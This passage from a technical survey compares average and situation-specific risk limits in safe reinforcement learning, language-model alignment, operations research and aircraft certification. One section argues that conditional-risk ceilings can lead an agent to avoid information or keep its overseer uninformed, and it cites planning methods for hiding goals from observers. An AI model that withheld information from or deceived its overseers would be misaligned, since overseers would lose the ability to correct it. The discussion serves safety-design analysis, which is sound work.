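The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that the limiting policy is optimal. The proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, and that reward is concave in the policy and predicted violation is convex in it. Reward in reinforcement learning generally isn't concave in the policy, so the theorem applies to an idealized version of the algorithm. The theorem also doesn't guarantee safety during training.

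The experiments used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments where robots must reach targets, press buttons or move quickly without entering hazards or exceeding speed limits. Over five training runs per task, ALaM had the best overall combination of reward and cost. A single multiplier and an earlier multiplier network both oscillated heavily, and two methods designed to dampen the oscillations often reduced reward. ALaM's learned multipliers also reflected how dangerous different states were. As the robot's speed increased, the penalty rose in the area around an obstacle, because the robot needed more distance to brake.

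However, the experiments allowed some violations. To avoid excessive caution, the method trained the agent towards keeping F at or below 0.1 in each state, where F is the expected number of future unsafe steps, with later steps discounted. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, that limit allows a 10% chance of one immediate unsafe step, or one certain unsafe step about 230 steps ahead.

### Reachability values

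Hamilton–Jacobi reachability measures the worst violation in the rest of a run instead of adding up costs. Let h(s) be positive when state s violates the constraint, and let V(s) be the smallest maximum of h that any policy can achieve from s onward. If V(s) is at most zero, some policy can avoid every future violation. For the car, let h be its distance past the wall, which is negative before it reaches the wall. At 30 metres from the wall, hard braking stops the car 5 metres short, so V is −5. At 20 metres, V is +5 because the car needs 25 metres to stop.

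In a deterministic system, the agent can calculate this value one step at a time:

Q(s, a) = max{h(s), V(s′)}, where V(s) is the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. Where V is at most zero, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those for which Q is at most zero. Where V is positive, no action can satisfy the constraint, and the agent minimizes the worst violation. This resembles minimizing the remaining risk on the bridge, except that the agent minimizes the size of the violation rather than its probability.

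The set of allowed actions may have gaps. For example, a drone facing an obstacle can pass on the left or the right but not fly straight ahead. Many learning algorithms choose actions from a bell curve around a single average, which can put the drone's course between the two safe options. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) instead uses a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action over several steps, so it can learn to go left in some runs and right in others. Reward guides the refinement in states that the algorithm judges feasible, and the reachability value guides it elsewhere.

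The experiments compared SSM with four other methods on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which simulated robots must move as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. The cost is the number of time steps a robot spends above the limit. All results are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Safety objective | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
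| CAL | Average cost of at most 25 | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| ALGD | Average cost of at most 25 | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| RAC | State-wise | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| RESPO | State-wise | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| SSM | State-wise | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

SSM almost eliminated violations, and on HalfCheetah it earned more reward than both methods with an average budget. But RAC, which also uses reachability values, had by far the highest cost of any method on HalfCheetah. In two of its five training runs, the final policy broke the speed limit at almost every step. A state-wise objective therefore doesn't ensure state-wise safety if the algorithm learns the values incorrectly.

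Li and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their method. They prove that if the learned values are never wrong by more than ε, an agent that requires Q to be at most −ε will never mistake an infeasible state or action for a feasible one. But they have no general way to establish ε, and their experiments used a threshold of zero. The analysis also assumes deterministic dynamics, so it doesn't cover a gust of wind or a mechanical fault.

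### Safety critics

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation, now or later. If it is accurate, its output is the conditional risk after the agent has chosen an action. Zhao and colleagues describe a method called Conservative Safety Critics, in which the agent draws actions from its policy until the critic's estimate for one is no higher than a threshold. This limits the estimated risk of each action, and the critic is designed to overestimate danger to leave a margin for error.

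Repeated drawing is slow, and it fails when no action is safe enough. On the bridge in Route 2, both crossing methods exceed a 10% threshold, so the agent would draw forever unless the designer gave it a fallback. A related method, the Unrolling Safety Layer, starts with the policy's action and adjusts it in small steps until the critic's estimate is acceptable. In several benchmarks, it caused no violations after training.

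Neither method has a guarantee that holds with an imperfect critic. Zhao and colleagues note that the Unrolling Safety Layer would need a perfect critic for a formal guarantee of state-wise safety, which is hard to prove. Early in training, the critic has little experience to learn from. An agent that learns only from its own experience must also encounter some violations before the critic can predict them, which is a serious drawback when harm is irreversible.

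### Shields with a backup controller

A shield checks each action the learned policy proposes and replaces any that look unsafe with a backup action. The designer has to verify only the backup controller, which can be much simpler than the learned policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies shielding to systems whose dynamics the agent has to learn. The designer provides a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system safe forever.

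Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and the backup controller then took over for a fixed number of steps. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. For each future step, the shield calculates a range that should contain the true state with high probability. It allows the action only if all these ranges lie within the safe set and the last one lies within the backup controller's region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts immediately.

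The shield therefore limits the conditional risk the agent would face if the backup controller took over. The learned policy may take risky actions as long as the backup could still recover. If recovery fails with probability at most ε at each step, Boole's inequality limits the total harm probability to the sum of ε over all steps. In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, the tolerance was 0.01% per step over 1,000 steps, which guarantees at least a 90% chance of a safe run. The guarantee also assumes that the statistical model is well calibrated.

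Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shield with two methods that limit expected cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) keeps each policy update small, and PPO-Lagrangian uses a single multiplier. The table shows the average reward at the end of training in four of the ten tasks, with the share of safe runs in brackets.

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
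| Balance a pole on a cart at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Reach a target past an obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hop forward without falling | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The shielded agent was safe in every run in all ten tasks, but the amount of reward it gave up varied. On the cart, it earned about a fifth as much as CPO, which failed in 2% of runs. Part of this loss comes from the particular shield, because another shielding method that was given the exact dynamics earned 65.1 with no failures. For the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The backup controller kept the robot upright, which earned the full reward for staying healthy.

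The comparison is uneven because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had neither a backup controller nor a known safe region. Shielded agents also caused some violations early in training, before the statistical model was well calibrated. At the end of training, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield.

### A cap on the probability of failure for real robots

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) at the California Institute of Technology require a robot to stay within its safe set for an entire run with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that a limit on cumulative cost can imply this requirement if the designer chooses the cost carefully.

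In a run with n steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/n and each safe step has a cost of −δ/n. The −δ/n terms add up to −δ over the run, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total cost is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of having any unsafe step can't be greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so it is also at most δ.

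A policy can meet the cap on the probability of a violation but fail the cost limit. Suppose δ is 5%, and one run in a hundred contains 100 unsafe steps while the others contain none. The probability of a violation is 1%, which is within the cap, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 1, far above the cost limit. The cost limit is therefore a safe but stricter substitute for the cap.

Discounting weakens the result because later violations count for less. The proof then shows only that the probability of failure is at most δ multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of the run. With 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, this factor is about 30, so a cost limit designed for a 1% failure probability guarantees only that the probability is at most about 30%. Mestres and colleagues show that a designer can correct for this by tightening the cost limit, but doing so makes the constraint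 even more restrictive.

Their algorithm changes the policy in the direction closest to the one that most improves reward, under a constraint meant to keep it within the safety limit. They prove that if the first policy is safe, later ones are likely to exceed the limit by at most a small amount. That amount depends on how many sample runs the algorithm uses and on any systematic error in its estimates. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards the same amount as training continues.

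The researchers trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation to walk, squat and crawl in ten-second trials. For walking, the constraints covered the height and tilt of the body and the point where its weight pressed on the ground. For crawling, the body and head had to stay at or below 20 centimetres by the end of training. The new method broke the constraints in far fewer trials than standard reinforcement learning and earned similar reward in walking. In squatting, it was safer and more successful than CPO, and it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian while earning about the same reward. Standard reinforcement learning with a safety penalty performed as well, but only when the researchers tuned the penalty to the task.

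The team also trained a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets among moving obstacles. It transferred the policies for both robots to the real machines without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that flew towards it. These experiments show that the method is practical but don't confirm its formal guarantee. The team used fewer sample runs and larger updates than the theory allows, and it has no tight estimate of the systematic errors. It also trained with the cumulative cost, because learning tended to stall when the only safety signal was whether a run had contained a violation.

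Even when its guarantee holds, this constraint caps only the total probability of harm over ten seconds, not the conditional risk after the robot has stumbled.

### Average and per-prompt safety in language models

The same question about averages arises with language models. Developers often train them with two scores, one that predicts how helpful people will find a response and one that predicts how harmful it is. A response counts as safe if its harm score is at most zero. A common approach maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average harm score over all prompts and responses at or below zero.

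*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a constraint applies only to average harm, very safe responses can make up for unsafe ones, which it calls "safety compensation". If a model gets a harm score of −10 on one prompt and 5 on another, its average is −2.5 and it meets the constraint, although the second response is unsafe. In one experiment, the initial model met the average constraint while nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training under the same constraint did not make it safer.

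Their method requires every response to every prompt to have a score of at most zero. It replaces each score C with max{C, 0}, so a safe response counts as zero however low its score and can't offset an unsafe one. During training, the algorithm improves only helpfulness when a response is already safe, and otherwise balances helpfulness against a penalty that grows as violations accumulate.

The table gives results for two small open models. Safe RLHF and SACPO both limit the average harm score.

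| Model and method | Average harm score | Safe responses | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | −0.19 |
| Rectified policy optimization | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | +2.90 |
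| Rectified policy optimization | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF met the average limit by a wide margin, yet 9.4% of its responses were unsafe. The per-prompt method improved the average only slightly but reduced the unsafe share to 3.9%. It still did not satisfy its own constraint, and the result depends on who judges safety. Peng and colleagues also had GPT-4 assess responses to a mostly different set of prompts, and it rated 72% of the per-prompt method's responses as safe, compared with 51% of Safe RLHF's.

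Replacing the harm score with a probability of harm would remove negative scores but not the underlying problem. A model that never causes harm on 95% of prompts and always does on the other 5% has the same average risk as one with a 5% risk on every prompt. A limit for each prompt restricts the risk conditional on that prompt.

A response can also go wrong partway through. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat each token, a word or part of a word, as an action. They leave the trained model unchanged and give each response a safety budget d. After every token, the remaining budget becomes

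zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − C) / γ, with z₀ = d,

where C is the safety cost of the latest token given the text so far. Ho and colleagues' allowance for the rover has the same form, but the rover subtracts the cost it expects, whereas here C is the actual cost. The budget therefore applies to every single response, like the sample-path constraint that Haviv proposed. Such a strict limit is realistic here because the next state is simply the old text plus the chosen token. A rover has no such control over whether the ground is rocky.

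Ji and colleagues prove that if a very large penalty applies whenever the budget runs out, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1, as long as some policy can. Their practical system, InferenceGuard, repeatedly generates several possible continuations and keeps the best ones. A small network predicts whether each continuation will lead to a finished response within the budget, and the system heavily penalizes those predicted to fail.

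On a standard set of test prompts, InferenceGuard kept 100% of responses within the budget when the underlying model was Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. With Alpaca-7B, which had none, it kept 91.04% within the budget, so about one response in eleven broke a limit that the best policy would, in theory, almost never break. InferenceGuard can choose only among the continuations it samples, and its predictions can be wrong. The safety score also comes from another learned model, and Ji and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee would hold against users who try to make the model misbehave.

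## Why a limit on conditional risk can make information unwelcome

Every limit on conditional risk, from a nested constraint to a safety critic's threshold, restricts a quantity that depends on what the agent knows. An agent can therefore stay within the limit either by avoiding danger or by not finding out that it is in danger.

### The hidden defect

Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of having a hidden defect. If it has the defect, using it for a task causes harm half the time. If it doesn't, the task is safe. The agent earns 10 units for completing the task without harm, and nothing if it aborts or causes harm. Before starting, the agent can run a free test that always correctly shows whether the machine has the defect.

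If the agent skips the test, its conditional risk is 0.1 × 50%, or 5%. This is within a 10% ceiling, so it may proceed, and its expected reward is 9.5. If it runs the test, it finds no defect nine times out of ten and completes the task safely. Otherwise it finds a defect, its conditional risk rises to 50%, and it must abort. Its expected reward is then 9 overall. A reward-seeking agent under the ceiling will therefore skip the test, and would give up as much as half a unit of reward to avoid learning the result, although testing would cut the total harm probability from 5% to zero.

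Since conditional risk must average 5% across the test's possible results, a test that can lower it can also raise it. Any ceiling from 5% up to just under 50% makes the test unwelcome. Under a 3% ceiling, the agent is not allowed to use an untested machine, so the test is welcome because it raises the agent's expected reward from zero to 9.

Now suppose the test works only after the machine has started, when nobody can stop the machine. The test cannot change what happens, so the total harm probability is 5% with or without it. But a plan that includes the test has a one in ten chance of reaching a state with a 50% conditional risk, which violates the ceiling. The same plan without the test meets the ceiling, so a designer could make a forbidden machine acceptable by removing the test.

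The same trick works on Route 2. If the agent travelled blindfolded and could not tell whether it had reached the bridge, its conditional risk would never exceed 5%, so the 10% ceiling would allow the route.

### Why a limit on the total never makes free information harmful

A free test cannot lower the best expected reward available to a planner whose cap on total harm probability is fixed at the start. The planner can run the test, ignore the result and follow any policy it could have followed without the test. This leaves the expected reward and total harm probability unchanged, so every policy that met the cap before still meets it. The test can also add new policies that use the result.

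This argument fails under a limit on conditional risk because the agent is not allowed to ignore what it has learned. Once it has found the defect, it can no longer choose to proceed anyway.

The same conclusion about free information holds in expected-utility theory when there is no constraint. Chambers and Quiggin (2001), in *Information and the Risk-Averse Firm*, credit Blackwell with the classic 1951 proof. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) sets out the usual model, in which the best achievable expected utility is a convex function of the agent's belief. Information replaces one belief with several possible ones that average to it. The average of a convex function over those beliefs is at least its value at the original belief, so information never lowers expected utility.

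A ceiling removes the convexity. Let p be the agent's probability that the machine has the defect. Under a 10% ceiling, the agent may proceed as long as p is at most 20%, for an expected reward of 10 × (1 − p/2). Above 20% it must abort and earns nothing. If p is 10%, the agent's expected reward without the test is 9.5. With the test, it has a 90% chance of finding no defect, which raises its expected reward to 10, and a 10% chance of finding the defect and earning nothing. The test therefore lowers its expected reward from 9.5 to 9.

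Caution alone does not make information unwelcome. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) considers a decision-maker who does not know the exact probabilities and judges each plan by its worst expected result under any plausible set of probabilities. Perfect information still never has a negative value, because the rule compares whole plans in advance and does not forbid any of them after an observation.

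The freedom to ignore information also has a drawback. Under a 10% cap on total harm probability, the agent earns more by always proceeding than by aborting when it finds a defect, so it ignores the warning and proceeds, like the cave rover of Ho and colleagues. It has no reason to avoid the test, but it gains nothing from running it.

The table compares the two kinds of limit for an agent that does not randomize and can abort after the test.

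| Limit | Reward without test | Reward with test | Value of test | Harm without test | Harm with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% cap on the total | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10% ceiling | 9.5 | 9 | −0.5 | 5% | 0% |
| 3% cap on the total | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0% | 0% |
| 3% ceiling | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0% | 0% |

An agent that only minimized harm would abort without testing. But if aborting itself carried a 1% risk of harm, this agent would also choose to test. It could then proceed safely in nine cases out of ten and abort in the tenth, reducing its total harm probability from 1% to 0.1%.

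### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers argued about this problem for more than a decade. It arose in chance-constrained programming, a planning method that Abraham Charnes and William Cooper presented in 1959. Charnes and Kirby's *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1965) had already distinguished two versions of the method for plans with several periods. A "total" chance constraint uses the probabilities as they stand at the start, while a "conditional" one uses the probabilities for each period given everything observed in earlier periods.

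Charnes and Kirby warned that after some observations no decision would satisfy a conditional constraint. Their models maximize the probability of reaching a target, and they counted such cases as contributing nothing to that probability. They also suggested restricting earlier decisions so that a permitted one always remained. They considered it much less satisfactory to assume that the problem never arises. If the agent with the hidden defect cannot abort, their first solution counts every run with a bad test result as a failure, although half of these runs would have succeeded. The test therefore lowers the plan's score from 95% to 90%, even though the agent's actual chance of success is unchanged. *Admissible Decision Rules for the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming* (1971) compared further interpretations of the probability in such constraints and examined how past decisions and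 observations should affect later limits.

*The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) defines the expected value of perfect information as the extra profit a planner could expect from knowing all the uncertain outcomes in advance. No survey could be worth more than this, so the expected value of sample information, which is the value of a partial or imperfect survey, should lie between zero and that amount.

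*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example of a chance-constrained problem in which sample information has negative value and perfect information is worth even less. The hidden-defect example can produce the same order. If a weaker test finds only half of all defects and never gives a false alarm, the agent aborts in 5% of cases under the 10% ceiling and has an expected reward of 9.25. The weaker test therefore has a value of −0.25, which is a smaller loss than the perfect test's −0.5.

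Charnes and Cooper replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They disputed that Blau's results amounted to a dilemma, and complained that he had only sketched how they connected to broader disagreements between Bayesian and classical statistics. The distinction from 1965 explains much of the dispute. Under a total constraint, free information cannot have a negative value if the planner may ignore it. An example like Blau's must therefore apply the limit again after the information arrives, or exclude the policies that ignore it. Defenders of chance constraints can reject the dilemma if they treat the constraints as limits on a whole plan, but not if they want the limit to hold after every observation.

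Hogan, Morris and Thompson then widened the dispute in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) by comparing chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can take corrective action after learning the outcome. They concluded that chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people applied it with enough care. Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that their critics had again analysed a simple artificial example incorrectly. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan, Morris and Thompson called this issue tangential to their conclusions.

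Jagannathan tried to reconcile chance-constrained programming with Bayesian decision theory. *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) considers a planner who is unsure of a probability distribution and can draw a sample from it before deciding. Jagannathan gave the planner a utility function, so that the expected value of information was never negative. LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that this changed the problem, so it could not refute Blau's example. In *Response*, Jagannathan gave a counterexample to LaValle's claim about the form the utility function had to take. Nau reviewed the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information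 within chance-constrained programming.

The hidden defect supports LaValle's conclusion. A utility function lets a large enough reward offset a slightly higher risk, but a cap does not. Replacing the cap with a utility function may be a good idea, but doing so wouldn't show that information is harmless under the cap.

### Requiring inspections

An overseer who wants to keep the ceiling could require the test. In the example, the agent would then earn 9 units and never cause harm. Aircraft regulators similarly require inspections to catch latent failures, which are faults that nobody notices when they occur.

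The overseer must also specify how good the test has to be. Suppose the chance of a defect is 30%, so that an untested machine has a 15% risk and cannot be used under the 10% ceiling. With a perfect test, the agent has an expected reward of 7. With a test that misses 7 out of every 12 defects, its expected reward rises to 7.875. This test finds a defect in 12.5% of machines. Among the rest, one in five is defective, so the conditional risk is 10% and the agent may proceed. The total harm probability is then 8.75%, compared with zero under the perfect test.

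An inspection also has to happen while the agent can still act on the result. A later one can only show that the agent is above the ceiling. An overseer can require only the tests it knows about, so the agent may still prefer a different machine or method whose defects no one knows how to detect.

### Basing the ceiling on other information

The overseer could instead calculate the conditional risk from its own information. If the overseer has the test result, the agent gains nothing by not looking at it. But if the overseer depends on the agent for information, the agent has a reason to keep the overseer uninformed.

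Planning methods for influencing an observer already exist. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) gives an agent a model of how an observer forms beliefs, and the agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on those beliefs. The agent can make its current sub-task easier to recognize, which helps a human collaborator, or it can hide its goal. When the agent hides its goal, the model assumes that the observer doesn't know it may be deceived. Modeling an overseer who expects deception would require game theory, which the paper leaves out.

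A stricter rule would base the risk on the actual facts, whether or not anyone has checked them. If those facts include whether the machine has the defect, using an untested machine has a 10% chance of putting the agent in a state with a 50% risk, so the ceiling forbids it. The agent must test the machine or abort. When the agent cannot stop the machine, this rule forbids the plan with or without the test, so removing a warning light no longer makes the plan permissible.

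Someone has to decide which facts the risk calculation includes. If it included everything that determines the outcome, the risk in every run would be either 0% or 100%, and any limit below 100% would forbid all harm. So the overseer needs a list of relevant facts, such as the condition of particular parts, and the limit will not cover dangers that depend on facts missing from the list.

### Putting a price on harm

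The last option is to drop the cap and subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the agent's reward. The agent then maximizes ordinary expected utility, and free information can never make it worse off.

Suppose harm carries a penalty of 100 units in addition to the lost reward. Using an untested machine is then worth 9.5 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 units. With the test, the agent aborts when it finds a defect and expects 9 units, so the test is worth 4.5. If the agent cannot abort, the test is worth nothing, but the agent still has no reason to avoid it. The agent aborts only if the penalty is above 10 units. With a penalty of 5 units, for example, using a machine with a known defect is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5, or 2.5, which is better than aborting, so the agent ignores the warning.

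Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, recommend a version of this approach to engineers. They point out that an engineer following a cap would reject a design that is certain to be safe if it costs a penny more than one that barely meets the cap. A company could find that choice hard to defend in court after an injury. In another example, an engineer designs a beam to be as light as possible while limiting the probability that it bends too far. The cap leads to the same width whether the material is light or heavy, although widening the beam adds much less weight if the material is light.

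Many engineers find utility functions difficult to specify, so Bordley and Pollock ask them instead to maximize the probability that the product meets all its safety constraints and reaches a performance target whose exact level is uncertain. Suppose that completing the task always reaches the target, and aborting it still does so 60% of the time. The agent then succeeds with probability 95% without the test, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96% if it tests and aborts when it finds a defect.

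If aborting reached the target only 40% of the time, however, the agent would do better to use a machine it knew to be defective, which succeeds 50% of the time. The method scores an unsafe outcome the same as a safe one that misses the target. This may be reasonable when a failure ruins only the product, but it gives too little weight to harm when a failure could kill someone.

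## Average and situation-specific risk in aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars

Aircraft regulators cap the probability of a crash rather than putting a price on it, and their main numerical cap has long applied to an average. The maker of an airliner must show that each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, has an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. European and US regulators have now added limits for aircraft already in a dangerous condition. The same choice between limiting average risk and limiting risk in each situation has come up in satellite navigation, nuclear power and self-driving cars.

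### One in a billion per flight hour

*CS-25 Amendment 24*, a 2020 revision of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's standards for large aircraft, explains where the figure comes from. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore wanted system failures in a new design to cause no more than one serious accident per ten million flight hours. Nobody can check that total until every system on the aircraft has been analysed numerically, so the regulators assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions. They gave each an equal share of the 10⁻⁷ total, which is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

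This divides the risk budget equally, like the early planners' equal limits for each step. If a maker cannot practicably meet 10⁻⁹ for one condition, the guidance also allows it to use well-proven design methods and show that all the catastrophic conditions together stay at about 10⁻⁷.

Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. A "hazardous" condition, which might kill a small number of people, must be no more likely than about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. A "major" one, which significantly reduces safety margins, must be "remote", meaning no more likely than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

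All these figures are averages over every flight the fleet might make. *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a rule proposed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, contrasts this average risk with specific risk, the risk on a flight where a particular condition exists, such as an undetected fault. Average risk corresponds to total harm probability, expressed per hour, and specific risk corresponds to a kind of conditional risk.

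Under one older requirement, designers must assume that any single failure can happen, however improbable, and ensure that none would be catastrophic. The FAA accidentally dropped this requirement from its general rule in 1970, but manufacturers kept following it.

### One failure away from catastrophe

In May 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a control valve of a thrust reverser, the device that redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. A short circuit and the faulty valve together caused the reverser to deploy in flight, killing 223 people.

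The contaminated valve was a latent failure, and an average can hide the danger of such failures. Suppose one flight in ten million has a latent failure, and a second failure with a probability of 1% per hour would then destroy the aircraft. The average probability of losing the aircraft is 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. But the few flights with the latent failure face a 1% risk every hour.

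The FAA also reviewed reports of faults that had not led to accidents. In one case, a fire extinguisher switch had failed unnoticed, so an engine fire could have become uncontrollable. In others, hidden faults in the system that extends the wing's flaps and slats could have combined with a second failure to cause a loss of control.

FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule, took effect that September. Its § 25.1309(b)(5) covers every catastrophic condition that results from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things:

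- It is impractical to add further fault tolerance, such as a monitor that reveals the first failure or a backup that makes the second one survivable.
- Once any single latent failure has occurred, the average probability that later failures complete the catastrophe is remote, or about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour at most.
- For each possible second failure, the probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1/1000.

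The average limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour still applies and is often the strictest. If a latent failure has a probability of 1/1000 and the second failure has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the combined probability is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the average limit. A design at the 10⁻⁵ limit therefore needs a latent failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or less, and a design at the 1/1000 limit needs a second failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour or less.

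In the earlier formula for total harm probability, p was the chance of entering a high-risk state and m was the risk once there. The rule caps p, m and their product. It is looser than a full risk ceiling because m is the risk per hour, not the risk until the next inspection. In one respect it is stricter than a ceiling based on what the crew knows, because the limit of 10⁻⁵ applies given that the failure exists, whether or not anyone has found it. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by leaving out a warning light, unlike the designer of the machine with the hidden defect, who could gain by concealing it.

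### How the limits work in practice

The table shows four of the failure pairs in EASA's worked example of the matching European rule. The probability of each latent failure is for the worst case, the last flight before a scheduled inspection.

| Latent failure | Its probability | Second failure, per hour | Both, per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails: A is too likely |
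| B | 0.001% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails: second failure is too likely |
| B | 0.001% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails: B's second failures total 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 0.001% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Passes |

Together the four pairs have a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so the design meets the average target, but three of them break the new limits. The last two pairs are equally likely, but only one meets them, because failure B leaves the aircraft exposed to two different second failures.

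The remedies differ too. Failure A occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can stay hidden for 1,000 hours. Inspecting every 250 hours would reduce its probability to 1/1000. More frequent inspections would make failure B rarer but would not make flying with it any safer, so the manufacturer has to make the second failures less likely or add another layer of protection. After the Lauda Air accident, the FAA required a third lock on the thrust reverser, so that an in-flight deployment would take three failures instead of two.

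The FAA treats jammed flight controls similarly. Manufacturers had generally been unable to show that jams were extremely improbable, so the FAA now tells them to assume that a jam has happened. The aircraft must still be able to land safely, and any further failures that could prevent this must have a combined probability of 1/1000 or less. If there is no practical way to demonstrate recovery from a jam because it occurs immediately before touchdown, the manufacturer must instead minimize the risk of such a jam as far as practical.

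### The FAA's reasons and its critics

Both numbers reflect what was considered practical, not a calculation of how much risk passengers should accept. An advisory group of regulators and manufacturers chose 10⁻⁵ because components in systems with backups had typically achieved it. A stricter limit might have forced manufacturers to redesign systems with acceptable safety records. The 1/1000 figure came from specialists in flight controls and engines, who considered it practical. Safety analyses showed that the probability of a latent failure between inspections very rarely exceeded it. The group wanted to say "on the order of" 1/1000, but the FAA and its Canadian counterpart dissented because the phrase would have made the limit less precise.

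The 2022 proposal would have applied the 1/1000 limit to every significant latent failure, meaning any that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, unless the manufacturer proved this impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would cover even a latent failure that could cause an accident only in combination with three or four others. The FAA agreed and moved the figure into its guidance as one possible way to comply. The final rule requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to keep them from staying hidden longer than necessary.

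Garmin also won an exemption from this requirement for systems that would meet the average limits even with the latent failure already present. The exemption is sensible, because a state in which the risk of catastrophe is still below 10⁻⁹ per hour is hardly a high-risk state.

Garmin asked whether the FAA had justified applying specific limits to systems that had never had them. The FAA replied that manufacturers already had to meet nearly identical European requirements, so its rule would add little or no cost. That is a good reason for the two regulators to align their requirements, but it doesn't show that the limits are worth their cost.

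EASA's *Specific risk and standardised criteria for conducting aeroplane-level safety assessments* (2014), the proposal behind Europe's rule, did not make a strong safety case for it either. It rated doing nothing as neutral for safety because the agency had identified no pressing safety issue. It favoured the change largely because inconsistent American and European rules would burden manufacturers. The option of applying the same rigour to all aircraft, including small ones, scored best on safety but extremely badly on cost.

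The two rules now differ mainly in wording. The European rule requires proof that more "redundancy" is impractical, while the FAA uses the term "fault tolerance" to avoid appearing to prescribe a particular design. The European text also lacks Garmin's exemption.

A limit on one dangerous state can also increase the danger elsewhere, as the FAA acknowledged in its proposal. Meeting the 1/1000 figure might require complex or invasive checks between flights, and mechanics could make mistakes during them. A less frequent inspection in a maintenance facility might then be safer overall, even though the fault could stay hidden longer.

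### Satellite navigation

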